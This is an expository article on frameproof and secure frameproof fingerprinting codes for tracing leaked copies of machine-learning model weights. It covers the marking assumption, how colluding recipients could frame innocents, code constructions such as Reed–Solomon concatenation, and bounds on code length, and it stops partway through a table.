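# Frameproof codes and coalitions that make a leaked model point to an innocent recipient

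## Marked copies, coalitions and the marking assumption

In digital fingerprinting, framing means making a copy whose hidden marks point to someone who had no part in leaking it. A distributor gives the same digital object to many people and hides a different pattern of marks in each copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. Recipients who pool their copies can compare them, find some of the marks and change those. The altered pattern may match one the distributor gave to somebody else. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the mid-1990s, at first for software, documents and images. It now also arises for machine-learning models, because a developer may give the weights of one model (the learned numbers that determine what it does) to many customers or partners.

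A developer trains one model and prepares a separate copy for each recipient, meaning each person or organisation that will hold the weights. Each copy contains n hidden marks, which are positions that each carry one symbol, usually a bit. The sequence of symbols in a recipient's copy is that recipient's codeword. The developer keeps the list of all codewords, called the codebook. If a copy later appears on a file-sharing site, the developer reads its marks and compares the resulting sequence, called the extracted word, with the codebook. Much of the literature calls a codeword a fingerprint, and some authors call it a watermark.

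Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, set out such an arrangement for models that turn text into images. Their recipients may hold the weights themselves, since some need to keep their data private or to adapt the model locally. A decoder network reads a word of d bits from any image that a suspect copy has generated. For each recipient i the developer then computes the share of matching bits,

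p(i) = (number of positions at which the extracted word agrees with codeword i) / d,

and names the recipient with the highest share, provided that this share exceeds a threshold τ. If no share exceeds τ, the developer names nobody.

This works well enough against a recipient who acts alone, but less well against a coalition, which is a group of recipients who pool their copies. Two recipients can average the weights of their copies, number by number, with almost no effort. Fei and colleagues warn that the merged model may then carry no registered codeword, or that the developer may attribute it to people who took no part. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) point out in *BlackCATT* that one person could also act as a coalition in federated learning, where a number of data owners train a shared model without handing over their data, by posing as two participants and collecting two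 copies.

The theory of coalitions assumes that the developer is honest and that the threat comes from other recipients, but innocent recipients face other dangers too. A thief may take a copy from a recipient's server and publish it. The distributor may also be dishonest. *Collusion-resistant and privacy-preserving P2P multimedia distribution based on recombined fingerprinting* (Megías and Qureshi, 2017) describes a merchant who knows every buyer's marks, releases one buyer's copy and accuses that buyer. Asymmetric fingerprinting, a separate line of cryptography, guards against such merchants by letting them learn only part of each buyer's codeword, which is enough to trace a leak but not to fabricate one.

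### The code and the embedding

A fingerprinting scheme has two layers. The code assigns symbols to each recipient, and the embedding determines how a copy stores a symbol and how the developer reads it back.

Fei and colleagues, for instance, store bits in the coefficients of an extra normalisation module, a small block that rescales signals inside the part of the model that produces the final image. A trained encoder network computes these coefficients from the recipient's codeword, so the developer can issue a new copy without retraining the model. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues work with classifiers, models that sort inputs into q classes. They train each copy to give a prescribed class label to each of T special inputs, known as triggers, so the marks have no particular place in the weights. All copies share the same triggers but differ in the labels they give. Each trigger is a mark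 and the label a copy gives it is the symbol, so the alphabet has q symbols instead of two.

Either of these schemes can use any codebook with the right length and alphabet. Because the code is separate from the scheme that embeds it, a mathematician can prove theorems about words without knowing anything about neural networks, and those theorems hold for every medium in which coalitions are as limited as the proofs assume. However, the proofs also assume that the embedding has no errors. If a coalition can do more to the marks than the code's designer assumed, the proof is still correct but no longer guarantees that innocent recipients are protected.

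The embedding also limits which codes a developer can use. Fei and colleagues doubt that existing ways of marking generative models can store enough bits for the redundancy that collusion-resistant codes need. Partly for this reason, they instead make merged models produce bad images.

Amiri's doctoral thesis, *Fingerprinting Codes* (2010), divides a code into a matrix of codewords and an accusation algorithm, the rule the developer uses to match an extracted word to a recipient. Whether an innocent recipient can be framed depends on both. If the extracted word matches no codeword exactly but is closest to an innocent recipient's, a developer who picks the nearest codeword accuses the wrong person, while one who requires an exact match accuses nobody. The basic definitions assume exact matching, which is the simpler case.

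### Framing with plain serial numbers

The simplest codebook is a list of serial numbers. For example, four binary marks allow sixteen words, one for each of sixteen recipients.

Recipients 0011 and 0101 compare their copies. The first mark is 0 in both and the fourth is 1 in both, so the comparison doesn't reveal those marks. The second and third marks differ, so the pair can set each of them to 0 or 1. They can therefore produce their own two words and also 0001 and 0111, which belong to innocent recipients. If they leak a copy marked 0001 and the developer scores each recipient by the share of matching bits, the holder of 0001 scores 100%. The two culprits score 75% each, but so do the innocent holders of 0000 and 1001, so the developer cannot pick out the culprits by checking the runners-up either.

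The holders of 0000 and 1111 have copies that differ at every mark. Together they can produce all sixteen words, so they can frame any of the other fourteen recipients.

Two recipients whose codewords differ at d marks can together produce 2^d words. If every word is assigned to a recipient, 2^d − 2 of these belong to other people. The pair counts for the sixteen recipients are as follows.

| Marks at which the two copies differ | Pairs of recipients | Words the pair can write | Innocent recipients the pair can frame |
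|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

Of the 120 possible pairs, 88 can frame somebody. Longer serial numbers increase the risk of framing if the developer assigns every possible number. Twenty binary marks are enough for about a million recipients. Two recipients with random numbers differ at ten marks on average, and a pair that differs at exactly ten can produce 1,024 words, 1,022 of which belong to other recipients.

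Larger coalitions can write more words. If the holder of 1001 joins the holders of 0011 and 0101, the three copies also differ at the first mark, and the group can write all eight words that end in 1, five of which belong to outsiders. Adding a member never reduces what a coalition can write, because any mark that already differed between two copies still differs. Designers therefore state a code's protection for coalitions of up to some size c.

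Framing differs from escape, in which the extracted word identifies no culprit and the leak stays unsolved. Framing puts the penalty on an innocent recipient. It also weakens correct accusations, because a guilty recipient can claim to have been framed by a coalition. Most authors describe colluders who want to escape. Billet and Phan's *Efficient Traitor Tracing from Collusion Secure Codes*, for example, describes colluders who try to remove their fingerprints so that nobody can identify them. But colluders can frame someone without intending to. When all sixteen serial numbers are in use, every word belongs to a recipient, so a pair that scrambles its differing marks at random to avoid identification will frame someone else unless it happens to write one of its own two words.

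Leaving some words unused can stop some coalitions from framing anyone. If the developer issues only the eight words with an even number of 1s, recipients 0011 and 0101 can still write 0001 and 0111, but no recipient holds those words, so the pair can escape but cannot frame anyone. Other coalitions can still frame innocent recipients. Recipients 0000 and 1111 can write the codewords of all six others, and recipients 0011, 0101 and 1001 can together write 1111. Leaving words unused therefore helps only if the developer chooses the unused words well. Frameproof codes are codebooks chosen so that no coalition of up to c recipients can write the codeword of a recipient outside the coalition.

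To frame a particular person, a coalition must know that person's codeword, which it can guess if the codewords are consecutive serial numbers. Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky (2003), in *Digital Fingerprinting Codes*, assume that everyone knows how the distributor generates codewords and that the distributor keeps secret only a key, which selects one code from a family. If the family contains a single code, the key hides nothing and the coalition knows everyone's codeword. A secret codebook makes it harder to choose a victim, but it does not protect the sixteen recipients above, because any word the coalition produces is someone's codeword.

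### The marking assumption

The serial-number example assumed that the pair could not change the first and fourth marks. James Shaw and Dan Boneh based their theory on this assumption. The theory goes back to a Princeton technical report of October 1994, Shaw and Boneh (1994), *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data*, which covered software, documents and images. They presented an extended abstract at the Crypto conference in 1995, and the journal version, Boneh and Shaw (1998), *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, also mentions music and video. Zhou and Zhou (2020), in *Wide-Sense 2-Frameproof Codes*, credit them with the first definition of a frameproof code.

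Barg and colleagues restate Boneh and Shaw's marking assumption, under which the members of a coalition can alter only the marks where at least two of their codewords differ. These marks are called detectable for that coalition. A mark is undetectable if all members have the same symbol there, and the copy they produce must keep that symbol. Whether a mark is detectable therefore depends on who is in the coalition. For example, the first mark is undetectable for a coalition with codewords 0011 and 0101, but becomes detectable if someone with codeword 1001 joins.

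The marking assumption rests on what recipients can learn by comparing their copies. Boneh and Shaw observe that anyone can compare two digital objects and find where they differ. Billet and Phan add that marked documents are identical apart from their codewords, so each difference reveals a mark and nothing else does. Where the copies agree, a mark looks like ordinary content. Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Improved upper bounds for wide-sense frameproof codes*, explain that recipients cannot remove or modify the marks because they do not know where the marks are or which symbols they carry. A coalition could try to hit the remaining marks by changing the object blindly in many places, but it would risk ruining what it wanted to leak.

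Under the marking assumption, a coalition fully controls every mark it can detect but cannot change the marks it can't detect. Real colluders may have less control over the detectable marks, which would only make the code safer. All the protection comes from the restriction on undetectable marks. Without it, a single recipient could write any word, and no codebook would prevent framing. Amiri similarly argues that tracing is impossible without some reasonable assumption about what a coalition can do, and the marking assumption is one candidate. The marking assumption sets no limit on computing power or skill. In the formulation of Barg and colleagues, a coalition may choose its word by any procedure, including a random one, and the code has to work against all of them.

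These conditions define a set. Let Q be the alphabet, with q symbols, and let X be the set of codewords that a coalition holds, each of length n. Let U(X) be the set of marks that are undetectable for the coalition. The feasible set of X is

F(X) = { y in Qⁿ : at every mark i in U(X), y has the symbol that all codewords in X share }.

The feasible set contains every word that matches the coalition's codewords in each position where they all have the same symbol. Zhou and Zhou list its other names in the literature as envelope, Boneh–Shaw descendant, and wide-sense descendant set. If the coalition has one member, every mark is undetectable and the feasible set contains only that member's codeword. This reflects the assumption that a recipient acting alone cannot alter any marks. If the coalition has d detectable marks, the feasible set contains q^d words.

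When the developer requires an exact match, a coalition can frame an outsider if and only if the outsider's codeword lies in F(X). An innocent recipient is therefore safe from a coalition when there is at least one mark at which all its members hold the same symbol and the recipient holds a different one. For example, a coalition holding 0011 and 0101 cannot change the first or last mark. It cannot frame the holder of 1001, who differs from both members at the first mark, or the holder of 0000, who differs from them at the last. It can frame the holder of 0001, who agrees with them at both marks. In a frameproof code, every innocent recipient must have at least one mark that distinguishes them in this way from each coalition of up to c others.

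### What a coalition can write at a detectable mark

The marking assumption determines what happens at undetectable marks, but not what a coalition can write at detectable ones. In the narrow-sense version, the coalition can write only symbols that its members hold at that mark, and the set of words it can produce is usually called the descendant set. In the wide-sense version, which Boneh and Shaw adopted, the coalition can write any symbol of the alphabet at a detectable mark. Both versions have an expanded form in which the coalition can also make a detectable mark unreadable, so that the developer finds a blank there.

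For example, suppose the alphabet is 0, 1 and 2, and two recipients hold 012 and 022. Only the middle mark is detectable. A question mark stands for an unreadable mark.

| What the coalition can put at a detectable mark | Words that 012 and 022 can write |
|---|---|
| A symbol that a member holds there | 012, 022 |
| Any symbol of the alphabet | 012, 022, 002 |
| A symbol that a member holds there, or a blank | 012, 022, 0?2 |
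| Any symbol of the alphabet, or a blank | 012, 022, 002, 0?2 |

The coalition can frame the recipient who holds 002 if it can write any symbol, but not if it can only copy its own symbols.

With binary marks this difference disappears. If two copies differ at a mark, one carries 0 and the other carries 1, so the coalition already holds the whole alphabet there. Barg and colleagues prove that blanks don't help the coalition either. The developer can replace each blank with a fixed symbol, say 0, and then apply the ordinary accusation rule. Blanks occur only at detectable marks, where the coalition could have written 0 itself, so every strategy that uses blanks has the same effect as one without them, and the developer's chance of error stays the same. Barg and colleagues conclude that all four versions pose the same problem in the binary case.

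For larger alphabets the argument breaks down at a definite point. A coalition of k recipients holds at most k different symbols at any mark. If k is smaller than q, some symbol is missing at every detectable mark, and Zhao and Zhang note that the feasible set is then always strictly larger than the descendant set. The trick with blanks also fails when the coalition can only copy. In the example, a developer who turns the blank in 0?2 into a 0 reads 002 and accuses an innocent recipient, although the coalition had no way of writing that word directly. (With wide-sense powers the trick works for an alphabet of any size, because there the coalition could have written the 0.)

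A code that withstands wide-sense coalitions also withstands narrow-sense ones, which can only copy and so can produce fewer words, but the reverse does not hold. Theorems about larger alphabets are therefore hard to compare unless the reader knows which version each one uses, and many results concern the easier, narrow-sense version. Zhou and Zhou remark that, to the best of their knowledge, frameproof codes are the only kind of fingerprinting code studied in the wide sense for its own sake. Barg and colleagues show that the choice of version also determines whether a developer with a large alphabet can ever trace a culprit without any chance of error.

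The difference between the narrow-sense and wide-sense marking assumptions matters to a developer who uses a classifier's labels as symbols, but not to one who stores bits. After merging, a classifier with ten classes may answer a trigger with a class that none of the original copies would have given. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues state the assumption in its narrow-sense form, which requires the merged model's answer to be among the labels of the coalition's members, and they count every other answer as a violation. Their count combines two cases that have different consequences for framing. If the members' labels differ at a trigger, a foreign label breaks the narrow-sense assumption but is allowed in the wide sense, so a wide-sense frameproof code would tolerate it. Changing a label that all the members shared breaks every version of the assumption. They describe the assumption as "very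 useful in the coding layer" but say that it does not always hold for marks of this kind.

In some media, even undetectable marks can be lost. Billet and Phan study decoder boxes for pay television, where the marks are cryptographic keys and each subscriber's box contains one of two possible keys at each position. A coalition that builds a pirate box can leave out any key, whether or not its members' keys differ there, as long as the box still decrypts often enough. This violates every version of the marking assumption. Billet and Phan compensate by lengthening the code. If a code of length ℓ is sufficient under the assumption, they issue one of length ℓ/β, which leaves ℓ usable marks after the coalition deletes a fraction 1 − β of them. For example, a code of twice the length tolerates the loss of half its marks. This method depends on Gábor Tardos's random code, whose marks are generated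 independently and all in the same way, so that any ℓ of them form a valid code.

Unlike a document or a key, a model can tolerate a small change to every weight at once. Random changes throughout a document soon damage it, which is much of the reason to believe that hidden marks in documents survive. Fei and colleagues report that averaging copies of an image generator marked by existing methods yields a model that still produces good pictures, but the word extracted from it matches none of the colluders well. Recipients of a model may therefore be able to disturb marks they have never located, so whether weights obey the marking assumption has to be tested by experiment.

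## Frameproof codes: how they work and how many recipients they serve

If marks do obey the marking assumption, a developer can prevent framing simply by choosing the right codewords. In terms of the feasible set F(X), a set of codewords C is c-frameproof when

F(X) ∩ C = X for every coalition X of at most c recipients.

Such a coalition can still write its own members' codewords, and perhaps many words that the developer never assigned, but no other recipient's codeword.

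A designer can check whether a code is c-frameproof without listing feasible sets. The code is c-frameproof exactly when, for every coalition of at most c recipients and every recipient outside it, there is at least one mark where all the coalition's members have the same symbol and the outsider has a different one.

Narrow-sense coalitions can only copy symbols that their members hold. Van Trung's *A tight bound for frameproof codes* proves that a weaker condition is enough against them. Under this condition, a mark separates an outsider from a coalition if no member has the outsider's symbol at that mark, even if the members' symbols differ from one another. With binary marks, the two conditions are the same.

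*Bounds and Algorithms for Frameproof Codes and Related Combinatorial Structures* (Dalai, Della Fiore and colleagues, 2023) represents the codebook as a table with one row for each mark and one column for each recipient. The table below uses this layout for a small code that Zhao and Zhang use as an example.

| | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 | Recipient 3 | Recipient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
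| Mark 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mark 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Recipients 1 and 2 both have 0 at mark 3, where the other two have 1. Recipients 1 and 4 both have 1 at mark 1, where the other two have 0. Every other pair also shares a value at some mark where the other two have the opposite value, so the code is 2-frameproof. It is not 3-frameproof, because recipients 1, 2 and 3 have both a 0 and a 1 among them at every mark and can write 111, which belongs to recipient 4.

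A large codebook has too many coalitions to run this test on each one. Only coalitions of exactly c members need checking, since adding members never reduces what a coalition can write, but about a million recipients can still form roughly 1.9 × 10¹⁷ coalitions of three. Designers therefore look for codes whose structure guarantees a separating mark.

### The identity code

The simplest frameproof code gives each recipient a private mark. The code has as many marks as recipients, and recipient i has a 1 at mark i and a 0 everywhere else. For four recipients, the codewords are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. Written as the rows of a table, they form the identity matrix, which gives the code its name.

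In the identity code, every member of a coalition that excludes recipient i has a 0 at mark i, so the members cannot detect that mark or write the 1 they would need to frame i. This holds even if all the other recipients pool their copies, so the code is c-frameproof for every c.

Protecting against coalitions of every size takes one mark per recipient, so a million recipients need a million marks. The developer must also reserve marks in the first copies for customers who may arrive later. No binary code can do this with fewer marks. To protect one recipient against all the others together, some mark must have one symbol for that recipient and the opposite symbol for everyone else. If there are three or more recipients, a mark can single out only one of them, so each recipient needs a separate mark.

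A larger alphabet lets a code serve more recipients only if colluders are limited, at each mark, to the symbols in their own copies (the narrow sense). Blackburn (2003), in *Frameproof Codes*, uses all words with exactly one nonzero symbol. With n marks and q symbols, this gives n(q − 1) codewords, one for each choice of mark and nonzero symbol. The code resists narrow-sense coalitions of any size. It fails against two colluders in the wide sense, where they can write any symbol at a mark where their copies differ. If one has a 1 at a mark and the other has a 0, they can write a 2 there and frame the recipient who holds it.

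### Concatenation

Most developers would accept protection against coalitions of moderate size if it needed far fewer marks. Boneh and Shaw reduced the number of marks in this way by combining two codes, a technique called concatenation. The outer code gives each recipient its own codeword of N symbols, drawn from an alphabet of q symbols, where q may be 16 or 32. The inner code is a short binary c-frameproof code with q codewords, one for each symbol. The developer replaces each symbol in a recipient's outer codeword with the matching inner codeword. If inner codewords have ℓ marks, each copy has N blocks of ℓ marks, or N × ℓ marks in total.

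The inner code can be an identity code, which is affordable when it has to serve only q symbols instead of every recipient. The outer code has to keep its codewords far apart. Its minimum distance D is the smallest number of places at which two of its codewords differ, and Boneh and Shaw require

D > N(1 − 1/c).

Any two outer codewords differ in at least D places, so they agree in at most N − D places, which is fewer than N/c. An outsider's codeword therefore agrees with each of the c colluders' codewords in fewer than N/c places. Together, these agreements cover fewer than N places, so in at least one place the outsider's symbol differs from every colluder's.

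In the corresponding block of marks, the colluders hold at most c inner codewords and the outsider holds a different one. The colluders can mix their bits freely within the block, but because the inner code is c-frameproof, the outsider's bit still differs from all of theirs in at least one mark. That mark is also part of the full code, so the concatenated code is c-frameproof, and it has as many codewords as the outer code.

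The *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) notes that frameproof codes tend to have a large minimum distance and a low rate, meaning they use many marks per bit of identity. A large distance is enough to make a code frameproof, but it isn't necessary. For example, any two codewords of the identity code differ at only two marks, yet it resists coalitions of every size.

### A code with 240 marks for a million recipients

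A Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code whose codewords come from polynomials, makes a suitable outer code. This example uses the field with 16 elements, a system of 16 numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). The developer gives each recipient a different polynomial

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴

with coefficients from this field. Each of the five coefficients can take 16 values, so there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 polynomials. The outer codeword lists the values of f at the 15 nonzero elements of the field, and so has 15 places with 16 possible symbols each.

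Two different polynomials of degree at most 4 agree at no more than four points, because their difference has at most four zeros. An outsider's codeword therefore matches each colluder's in at most four places, so three colluders together match it in at most 12 of the 15. In at least three places, none of the colluders has the outsider's symbol. The code's minimum distance is 11, and Boneh and Shaw's condition for c = 3 requires it to exceed 10.

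The inner code is a 16-mark identity code, which replaces each symbol with a block of sixteen bits containing a single 1. In each of the three places where the outsider's symbol differs from all three colluders' symbols, the outsider has a 1 at a mark where the colluders all have 0. The complete code has 15 × 16 = 240 binary marks and is 3-frameproof. For the same number of recipients, the identity code would need 1,048,576 marks, and plain serial numbers, which offer no protection, would need 20.

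The code can be reduced from 240 marks to 13 × 16 = 208, because three colluders cover at most 12 places and 13 are therefore enough. The developer doesn't need to store or search a codebook, since a recipient's five coefficients determine the codeword. The developer can also issue codewords over time, because any subset of a frameproof code is also frameproof.

Using four bits for each symbol instead of sixteen marks would reduce the total from 240 marks to 60, but it would give no protection. The sixteen four-bit words are plain serial numbers, so colluders can mix the bits of two symbols to make a third. Suppose one recipient's polynomial is the constant 0000 and another's is the constant 1111. Their copies differ at all 60 marks, so the two can write every possible word and frame any of the other 1,048,574 recipients. With the identity code, the same pair's copies share fourteen 0s in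 every block, and the only symbols the two recipients can write are their own.

On its own, the outer code is 3-frameproof only in the narrow sense. A developer could use trigger marks with the labels of a 16-class classifier as symbols. If merged copies gave only labels that some colluder's copy gives for the same trigger, 15 triggers would be enough for all 1,048,576 recipients. But if colluders can produce any label at a detectable mark, the two recipients with constant polynomials can again frame everybody. Choosing better codewords would help only a little. Zhao and Zhang prove an upper bound for wide-sense codes that holds for any alphabet size, and for 15 marks and coalitions of three it allows at most 3,006 recipients.

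The 240-mark code protects against up to three colluders but not four, because every recipient can be framed by some group of four others. Adding to the victim's polynomial a polynomial of degree 4 that is zero at exactly four of the 15 places gives the polynomial of another recipient, who agrees with the victim in those four places. Four such recipients, if their places together cover all 15, can copy the victim's codeword block by block. Only 20,475 recipients, about 2% of the total, agree with a given victim in four places, and at least three of the four colluders must be among them. Four recipients who meet by chance will therefore rarely be able to frame a particular person, but the theorem does not rule it out.

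### The largest possible number of recipients

We can judge such codes against the largest number of recipients that any c-frameproof code could serve. If a code has n marks, each with q possible symbols, we can split the marks into c blocks of at most ⌈n/c⌉ marks (n/c rounded up).

Every recipient must have at least one block whose contents nobody else shares. Suppose that recipient x had no such block. Then for each block some other recipient would have the same contents as x, and choosing one such person per block would give a coalition of at most c people. They could copy one block from each member and so write x's codeword, which is impossible in a c-frameproof code. The contents of a single block are therefore enough to identify each recipient. A block has at most q^⌈n/c⌉ possible contents and there are c blocks, so the code serves at most

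c · q^⌈n/c⌉

recipients. The proof uses only copying, so the bound holds for both versions of the marking assumption.

Blackburn, who adapted the argument from Staddon, Stinson and Wei, made the bound more precise. If n is not a multiple of c, some blocks are one mark shorter than others and have far fewer possible contents. For large alphabets this replaces the factor c with t, the remainder when n is divided by c (or c itself if there is no remainder). Blackburn then considered all possible choices of blocks at once and improved the factor to

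n / (n − (t − 1)⌈n/c⌉).

For example, with five marks and coalitions of three, the factor is 3 using c, 2 using the remainder and 5/3 using the refined formula. Blackburn also constructed codes for this case with (5/3)q² − (10/3)q + 5/3 codewords, so the factor 5/3 is correct for large q.

When n is one more than a multiple of c, the factor is 1. Van Trung proves that in this case no code can serve more than q^⌈n/c⌉ recipients if q is at least c, and that codes built from polynomials reach this limit if q is a large enough prime power. The outer code with 13 places and 16 symbols is one of these codes, so no code of that size that is 3-frameproof in the narrow sense can serve more than its 1,048,576 recipients. For 15 places, Blackburn's bound is 3,145,725, about three times what the Reed–Solomon code provides.

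Blackburn asked in 2003 whether the best bound from this method has the right leading factor for every c and n. Liu, Ma and Shangguan (2024), in *Near optimal constructions of frameproof codes*, proved that it does when the alphabet is large enough. Their probabilistic proof shows that suitable codes exist but does not give an explicit construction. The result changes little for a developer in practice, because even the best code serves at most about c times as many recipients as a Reed–Solomon code of the same length.

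Codes can serve many more recipients if colluders are weaker than the marking assumption allows. *Quantitative frameproof codes and hypergraphs* (Zhong, Huang and Zhang, 2025) studies coalitions of c members that can write a symbol only if at least s of them hold it. For large alphabets, the maximum number of recipients grows like q^⌈sn/c⌉, where q is the alphabet size and n is the number of marks. With 15 marks and coalitions of three that must follow the majority (s = 2), the exponent is 10, compared with 5 under the marking assumption. A developer could rely on such a code only with good evidence that colluders cannot favour one member's symbol over the majority's.

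### How many binary marks a code needs

A developer usually knows the number of recipients and wants to know how many marks to embed. The next table covers binary marks and at least 1,048,576 recipients. The third column gives the shortest code that combines a Reed–Solomon outer code with an identity inner code. The last column gives the lower limit from Blackburn's block bound, below which no binary code can serve this many recipients.

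| Largest coalition c | Outer code | Marks in the combined code | Marks that any code needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 places, 11 symbols | 121 | at least 39 |
| 3 | 13 places, 16 symbols | 208 | at least 56 |
| 5 | 21 places, 23 symbols | 483 | at least 89 |
| 10 | 31 places, 32 symbols | 992 | at least 167 |

The shortest possible code for coalitions of three thus has between 56 and 208 marks. The block bound grows only about in proportion to c, too slowly to be tight for large coalitions. *New Bounds For Frameproof Codes* (Shangguan, Wang and colleagues, 2014) gives stronger limits for small alphabets, including binary marks. It shows that the best rate, measured in bits of identity per mark, lies between constant multiples of 1/c² and (log c)/c². Zhao and Zhang later reduced the upper limit for binary codes to about 2(log₂ c)/c² when c is large.

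For M recipients, a binary code therefore needs at least about c² log₂ M / (2 log₂ c) marks when c and the code length are large. Dalai and colleagues show that a constant multiple of c² log M is enough, so the required length is known to within a factor of about log c. The length grows slowly with the number of recipients and much faster with the coalition size c. Squaring the number of recipients roughly doubles the length, while doubling c multiplies it by nearly four.

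The square of c appears in a short proof by Shangguan and colleagues that a binary code with fewer than c(c + 1)/2 marks never serves more recipients than it has marks. Suppose first that there are at least c + 1 recipients and that nobody has a private mark, meaning one where no one else has the same symbol. Take a recipient x and j others. At least c − j + 1 marks must separate x from those j people. If only c − j or fewer did, one could add, for each of those marks, a recipient who shares x's symbol there, and the resulting coalition of at most c could frame x.

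We can add c + 1 recipients one at a time and count the different combinations of mark and symbol they use. The first recipient uses n combinations, one at each mark. The second adds at least c new ones, the third at least c − 1, and the last at least one, which makes at least n + c(c + 1)/2 in total. But n binary marks have only 2n combinations, so n must be at least c(c + 1)/2.

In a shorter code with more than c recipients, somebody must therefore have a private mark. Everyone else has the same symbol there, so the mark does nothing to protect them. The designer can remove that recipient and the mark, then repeat the argument on the rest. Each step removes one recipient and one mark, so there are never more recipients than marks.

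The identity code is therefore the best choice for a small group of recipients. Zhao and Zhang prove that for c of at least 3 it stays the best choice up to about 0.86(c − 1)² marks, which is the stronger result once c reaches 6. For coalitions of ten, the limit is about 70 marks. A developer who shares a model with 50 partners and wants protection against any ten of them needs at least 50 marks, which is the number the identity code uses.

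Somewhat longer codes can serve more recipients than they have marks. Shangguan and colleagues give an example that uses an affine plane, a finite arrangement of points and lines in which exactly one line passes through any two points. An affine plane of order r has r² points and r² + r lines, with r points on each line. Each point represents a mark, and each line represents a recipient, who has a 1 at the points on that line and a 0 elsewhere. Two lines meet in at most one point, so r − 1 colluders cover at most r − 1 of the r points on an outsider's line. At any remaining point, the outsider has a 1 and every colluder has a 0. The code is therefore (r − 1)-frameproof and serves r more recipients than it has marks.

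For r = 4 this gives 16 marks, 20 codewords and protection against three colluders. This code can replace the 16-mark identity code in the earlier example, which lets the outer code use the field with 19 elements. With 13 places, the combined code still has 208 marks but serves 19⁵ = 2,476,099 recipients, more than twice as many as before.

Dalai and colleagues offer a fast algorithm for constructing codes close to the theoretical minimum in order of growth. It draws a random codeword with exactly w 1s for each recipient, then redraws pairs of codewords that share more than ⌊(w − 1)/c⌋ 1s until no such pair is left. After that, c colluders can cover at most w − 1 of an outsider's w 1s, so at least one 1 separates the outsider from the coalition. Because this argument again relies on counting agreements, the algorithm can check pairs of recipients instead of whole coalitions. For M recipients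 and n marks, the average running time is proportional to nM², whereas the running time of an earlier random construction grew as a power of M with an exponent that increased with c.

For codebooks of realistic size, the older combination with a Reed–Solomon code is shorter. For a million recipients and coalitions of three, it needs 208 marks, while the length formula for the algorithm's random code gives about 1,100. A Reed–Solomon code needs an alphabet with about as many symbols as the codeword has places, so the length of the combined code grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of recipients. The random code therefore becomes shorter eventually, but by these formulas only when the number of recipients far exceeds the population of the world.

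### What the guarantee covers

None of these proofs relies on secrecy, so a developer can publish the whole codebook. A coalition that knows its victim's codeword still cannot produce it, and outsiders can check the construction.

Under the marking assumption, if a coalition has at most c members and the word extracted from its leaked copy exactly matches a codeword, that codeword belongs to a member of the coalition. A recipient who leaks a copy alone leaves an exact match and is caught. Colluders can escape by producing a word that matches no recipient's codeword. Shangguan and colleagues note that researchers widely regarded frameproof codes as unable to trace culprits in general digital fingerprinting. The guarantee also does not apply if the developer finds no exact match and accuses the holder of the nearest codeword.

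The developer must choose c before issuing the first copy, without any direct way to find out how many recipients will collude. For a million recipients, raising c from 3 to 10 lengthens the Reed–Solomon code from 208 to 992 marks, each of which must fit into the model without harming its performance.

The protection can also fail if the coalition changes marks it cannot detect, sometimes just one. In the 208-mark code, three well-chosen colluders can together match their victim in 12 of the 13 places. In the remaining place, they may differ from the victim in only one mark, where all three copies have a 0 and the victim's has a 1. If they can change that bit, even by accident, they can reproduce the victim's codeword exactly. In the 240-mark code, they would have to change at least three such marks.

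## Secure frameproof codes and why no culprit can be named with certainty

A frameproof code protects innocent recipients as long as the developer acts only on exact matches. Colluders who want to escape will avoid an exact match, so the developer must then work out which coalitions could have produced the extracted word. With the identity code, where each recipient has a private mark, this may not narrow down the suspects. Recipients 1 and 2 hold 1000 and 0100, so they can set both private marks to 0 and leak a copy marked 0000. Recipients 3 and 4, who hold 0010 and 0001, can also produce 0000, and so can the other four pairs. A developer who accuses the first pair that fits may accuse two people who had no part in the leak.

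Let us say that a coalition explains a word if the word is in its feasible set. van Trung, Stinson and Wei (2000), in *Secure frameproof codes, key distribution patterns, group testing algorithms and related structures*, introduced codes in which a group of innocent people can never explain a leak by themselves. A code is c-secure frameproof when

F(X) ∩ F(Y) = ∅ for all disjoint coalitions X and Y of at most c recipients each.

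If a coalition of at most c recipients wrote the word, every coalition of at most c recipients that could have written it includes at least one of the culprits, but may also include innocent recipients. A c-secure frameproof code is c-frameproof because Y may be a single outsider, whose feasible set contains only that outsider's codeword.

In the doctoral thesis *Wide-Sense Fingerprinting Codes and Honeycomb Arrays*, Panoui explains why van Trung and colleagues settled for this property. Boneh and Shaw had already proved that no code can always identify a culprit, and frameproof codes did not help with tracing. Secure frameproof codes were a compromise between codes that always identify a culprit and codes that are only frameproof.

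### A code for four recipients

With binary marks, a code is c-secure frameproof exactly when any two disjoint coalitions of at most c recipients have a separating mark, at which all members of one coalition have a 0 and all members of the other have a 1. Neither coalition can change such a mark, so they cannot write the same word. Without a separating mark, they can, because at each mark either all members of both coalitions have the same bit, or at least one coalition can detect the mark and match the other.

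Codes with this property are also called separating codes in the *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes*. The idea is older than digital fingerprinting, and *Improved Constructions of Frameproof Codes* (2012) traces it to Rényi's 1960s papers on information theory.

The codewords 000, 011, 101 and 110 form a small 2-secure frameproof code. They are the codewords from the earlier example by Zhao and Zhang with every bit flipped. The code is 2-secure frameproof because each of the three ways to split the four recipients into two pairs has a mark that separates the pairs. The first mark separates 000 and 011 from 101 and 110, the second separates 000 and 101 from 011 and 110, and the third separates 000 and 110 from 011 and 101.

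Four of the eight possible words are not assigned to any recipient. If the developer finds one of them and assumes that at most two recipients colluded, the possible explanations are as follows.

| Extracted word | Pairs that can write it | Recipient in the clear |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 000 and 011; 000 and 101; 011 and 101 | 110 |
| 010 | 000 and 011; 000 and 110; 011 and 110 | 101 |
| 100 | 000 and 101; 000 and 110; 101 and 110 | 011 |
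| 111 | 011 and 101; 011 and 110; 101 and 110 | 000 |

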